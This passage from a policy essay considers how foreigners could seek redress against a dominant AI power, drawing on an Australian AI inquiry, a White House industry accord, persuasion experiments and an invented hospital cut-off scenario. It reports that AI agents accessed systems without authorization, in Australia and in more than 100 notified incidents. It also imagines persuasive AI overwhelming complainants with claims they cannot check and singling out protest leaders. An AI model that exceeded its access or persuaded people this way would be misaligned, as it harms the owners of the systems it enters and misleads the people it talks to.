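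The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings, and that the review recommended only that it "consider" making incident reporting mandatory. But the same day, the government announced plans for mandatory standards, prompt incident reports and a regulator to enforce them.

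One of the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report shows how hard it is to get a company to reveal its own faults. It would bar regulators from using what a company was required to report about possible unauthorized activity to penalize it, though they could still investigate independently. Companies would have less reason to hide an incident, but punishment for it would also be less likely. The law firm Piper Alderman's December summary, *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), stresses that none of the recommendations changes the law yet.

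By then the inquiry had obtained a public apology and strengthened the case for laws the government was already planning, but it had not bound anyone to new commitments. OpenAI's changed conduct might count as step three on the four-step scale if it lasts. But OpenAI also said it would welcome mandatory reporting, so Australia has not yet tested whether it could make the company accept something it opposed. Australia is also a rich country where AI companies want to sell and build, and a poorer country might have received the same email without a visit from the chief strategy officer.

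### What the White House accord offers foreigners

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page document. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

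The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these lets an outsider file a complaint, whether in the United States or abroad. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the companies also choose their own auditors, since the accord sets up no common one.

Foreigners could still benefit from the accord. The signatories promised to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what happened in Australia, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes language about a positive future for "the American people and the world". If the controls work, they will protect servers in Canberra as well as California, but the accord gives a server's owner no right to be told if they fail.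 The government task force that Trump announced five days later was to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others, but the list in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) includes no foreign governments.

### Whether the old sources of restraint would survive

Earlier complaint channels changed decisions when the institution needed something from outsiders, feared publicity or unrest, risked losing people to a rival, or could not rewrite the rules. AI dominance would probably weaken all of these constraints, some more than others.

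An outside enforcer needs something to withhold. AI companies still need customers, electricity, chips and land for data centres. The Australian committee tried to use this by proposing that companies give security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train them in Australia. A country with a large market or an essential factory could strike a similar deal until the hegemon found a substitute. *The Good Hegemon* describes how the United States made the development banks accept complaint bodies, but no larger shareholder could do the same to the United States. Its own courts and Congress could make it accept one, if enough Americans cared about foreigners' complaints.

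Publicity may last longer, because even a dominant company has employees and a dominant democracy has voters. But it depends on somebody finding out. Information Age reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search some 50 petabytes of records for more. No outsider could do that search without access to the records, so for harms of this kind, an independent evaluator inside the company would be more useful than a complaint form.

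Unrest gives foreigners little leverage over a dominant AI power. Chinese regulators responded to complaints about pollution because a local protest could end their careers, but a march in Jakarta threatens Indonesian politicians much more than it threatens anyone in Washington or San Francisco. Those politicians might put pressure on the dominant power, or they might police the march. If AI also makes surveillance cheaper and does the work of people who might strike, the dominant power's domestic unrest will become easier to withstand too.

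Exit works as long as users have an alternative. In September 2025 Anthropic barred all companies under majority Chinese ownership from its models, giving up revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours the Chinese company Zhipu released tools for moving to its own model. A truly dominant power would have no close rival, but people don't always need the best model. A hospital might manage well with a system two years behind the leader, so a power could dominate weapons research and still have little hold over radiology. Outsiders who maintain an adequate substitute could therefore keep some bargaining power even if they have lost the race to build the best model.

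Rules that the dominant power can't rewrite would be the hardest to get. The Commerce Department imposed its controls on Fable 5 by letter and lifted them by letter within three weeks. A treaty could give foreign users notice, reasons and an outside arbitrator. A state can withdraw from a treaty, much as the United States withdrew its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued, but the withdrawal would at least be public.

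### A persuasive answer to every complaint

The ruler in the earlier example had to grant some complaints to keep people believing in the channel. A hegemon with persuasive AI might be able to maintain that belief while granting fewer.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants in Britain rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI shifted ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional fundraiser increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and talking to the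 AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If a woman who had lost her benefits complained to a system built this way, it could answer with dozens of points about regulations, similar cases and her own file, and she would have no practical way to check most of them.

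These experiments differ from complaint handling because the participants had suffered no loss and the AI did not speak for an institution that had hurt them. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and complainants know their own misfortune very well. The effects on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after several months (usually about ten), and the effect on donations was undetectable four and a half months later.

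Fading may not help her, though. If she signs a settlement or lets a deadline pass on the day of the conversation, changing her mind by spring won't matter. The donation experiment is the closest parallel, because people had to act immediately and could not take the money back.

Low cost is probably the lesser danger. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and a typical conversation had six. At that pace, people could answer 10,000 complainants in about 1,600 hours:

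10,000 × 6 × 95 seconds ≈ 1,583 hours

Ten clerks could do the writing in a month, so a rich institution could already afford it, but the clerks would be less persuasive than the AI. None of the human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers, which suggests a machine could produce at least some of the voice effect.

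The hegemon could use the same conversations to find its opponents. Complaints show who is angry, who has persuaded the neighbours to sign, and sometimes what they plan to do next. Chinese cities could already use records from their 12345 hotlines to list persistent callers. The hegemon could go further by offering early, generous settlements to the people most likely to lead a protest, which would weaken the movement without jailing anyone.

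### The same tools in complainants' hands

Complainants could gain a lot from AI too. A villager could describe a problem in her own language and get back a complaint that cites the right policy and meets the deadline. Complaints to development banks do better when an NGO helps, but NGOs get far more requests than they can take on. Good software could give some of that help to everyone else.

AI could also find patterns that people miss when they review complaints one at a time. If 600 clinics in four countries lost access after the same software update, a system that read all their complaints could connect them in minutes. This would help answer the objection that complaint channels treat shared problems as separate cases, but only if somebody independent held the complaints. A dominant power that kept them to itself would learn of the pattern first and could settle with the clinics one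 by one. Complainants could avoid this by sending a copy of each complaint, with names removed, to a public register that the power didn't control.

When complaints are easier to write, they are a weaker sign of public anger, because software could have written them overnight. A register that confirmed each complainant was real would preserve some of their value as evidence, but somebody would have to keep its list of names safe. A group that drafts its case on the dominant power's own model may also be revealing its plans to that power, which could cut off the group's access.

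### Ten thousand complaints about hospitals

Suppose a dominant AI power cuts off the AI that 200 hospitals in another country use to read scans, citing a security risk, and restores it after 60 days. During those 60 days, late diagnoses harm 40 patients a day, or 2,400 in all. Ten thousand people complain, including patients, relatives and nurses. These numbers are invented.

With private, case-by-case relief, an AI answers every complaint within a day. It arranges for doctors in the hegemon's country to read the most urgent scans, which protects 5 of the 40 patients who would otherwise be harmed each day. Everybody else gets a sympathetic explanation and some advice. If 8,000 of the 10,000 people say they are satisfied, the hegemon can announce that it resolved 80 percent of complaints, even though the harm has fallen by only an eighth.

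A second kind of channel groups the complaints and publishes what they have in common. On day 30 it reports that all 200 hospitals are diagnosing cancer late, and that the security risk involves a feature none of them uses. The hegemon may then give way or ignore the report.

Under the third arrangement, a body that the hegemon doesn't control can suspend the decision while it investigates. On day 3, it orders the service restored for hospitals.

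| Channel | What the hegemon does | Patients harmed in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restores access on day 60 | 2,400 |
| Private relief | Helps 5 patients a day | 2,100 |
| Public, grouped findings | Gives way on day 30 | 1,200 |
| Public, grouped findings | Ignores them | 2,400 |
| Outside power to suspend | Obeys on day 3 | 120 |
| Outside power to suspend | Disobeys | 2,400 |

Private relief is certain to help a few people, whereas the effects of published findings and an order to suspend depend on how the hegemon reacts. If *q* is the chance that it gives way to the findings, they spare 1,200*q* patients on average, compared with 300 under private relief, so they do better when *q* is above 25 percent. An order to suspend does better than private relief if the hegemon is more than about 13 percent likely to obey it. This threshold is lower mainly because an order works faster, and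 most of the harm happens while people are still arguing about who was right.

The hegemon could offer private relief and also allow published findings. If the findings alone had a 50 percent chance of changing the policy, an average of 1,800 patients would be harmed. Adding private relief would reduce that number unless absorption was strong enough to lower the chance of a policy change below about 29 percent, a drop of more than two fifths.

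The example leaves out the possibility that the hegemon is right to cut off the service. If criminals were using the scan reader to break into hospital networks, restoring it on day 3 might harm more people than the cut-off did. An outside body would therefore need to see the secret evidence and be able to restore part of a service. Partial restoration seems feasible, since the US government let selected companies and agencies use Anthropic's models before it lifted the controls generally.

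The harder problem is getting the hegemon to obey. An order to restore a service achieves nothing if only the hegemon can restore it and refuses. The hospitals would be much safer if a neutral country held a working copy of the scan reader, perhaps an older version, that the outside body could release to them. The hegemon would be reluctant to hand over even an older version, so the hospitals would have to demand a copy before they came to depend on the service.

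### The case for a weak channel

Even private relief would spare 300 patients in the example, and it is hard to tell any of them that they should have gone without it to avoid making the dominant power look legitimate. Believing that legitimation is bad for people in general doesn't give anyone the right to refuse help on a particular patient's behalf.

Some weak channels have grown stronger, including the UN Ombudsperson's office and the complaint bodies of several development banks. A dominant AI power's channel might do the same, and the power would have to explain publicly why it was closing the channel if it tried to. In the meantime, complaints would leave a dated record that a later court or new government could use.

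This argument holds only while outsiders can put pressure on the institution. European judges pushed the Council to change its rules, and the United States pushed the banks. If nobody can push a dominant AI power, its channel will stay as weak as it began. People who expect a power to become dominant should therefore bargain for a channel while it still has rivals, needs foreign customers and cares what other governments think. They should first ask for a channel that can suspend decisions, since that would be the hardest feature to win later.

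### The case for refusing to take part

A nurse who asks the dominant AI power for an exemption from the cut-off is asking it for a favour and treating it as the proper judge of whether her hospital may read its own scans. Someone who denies that it has that authority may not want to help it act as a court, even if the channel is quick, polite and often generous.

Using a complaint channel can also weaken other people's claims. The EU's General Court relied partly on the American review court when it upheld data transfers to the United States, and IFC cited lenders' complaint channels as a reason not to help more borrowers in Cambodia. In July 2026 the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance with all 193 member states, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes. If a country asked such a meeting for binding rules on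 access, a dominant AI power could reply that it already answers every complaint within a day, and that reply would be more convincing if ten thousand users were satisfied with the channel.

The hegemon would also learn from the complaints how badly each hospital needed its service. A company could use that knowledge when negotiating prices, and a state could use it when seeking a country's vote at the UN.

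Refusing to use the complaint channel mostly harms the person who refuses. A patient who doesn't file may lose her life, with little effect on the dominant power, which may even cite the low number of complaints as proof that people are content. Refusal can restrain the dominant power only if many people join in and can also act in another way, such as by switching suppliers, suing, or getting their government to withhold a permit.

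People can, however, use a channel without endorsing it. The patient can ask for her scan while the hospitals' association declines a seat on the hegemon's advisory council, publishes its members' complaints, and refuses any settlement that requires silence or gives up a legal claim. Similarly, campaigners in Cambodia complained to CAO but stayed out of the UN and central bank's consultation. This approach would be harder against an AI hegemon, which could make silence a condition of restoring the service. The association would then have to choose between its members' patients now and the country's bargaining position later. It would have more freedom in that choice if it had already paid for a substitute.
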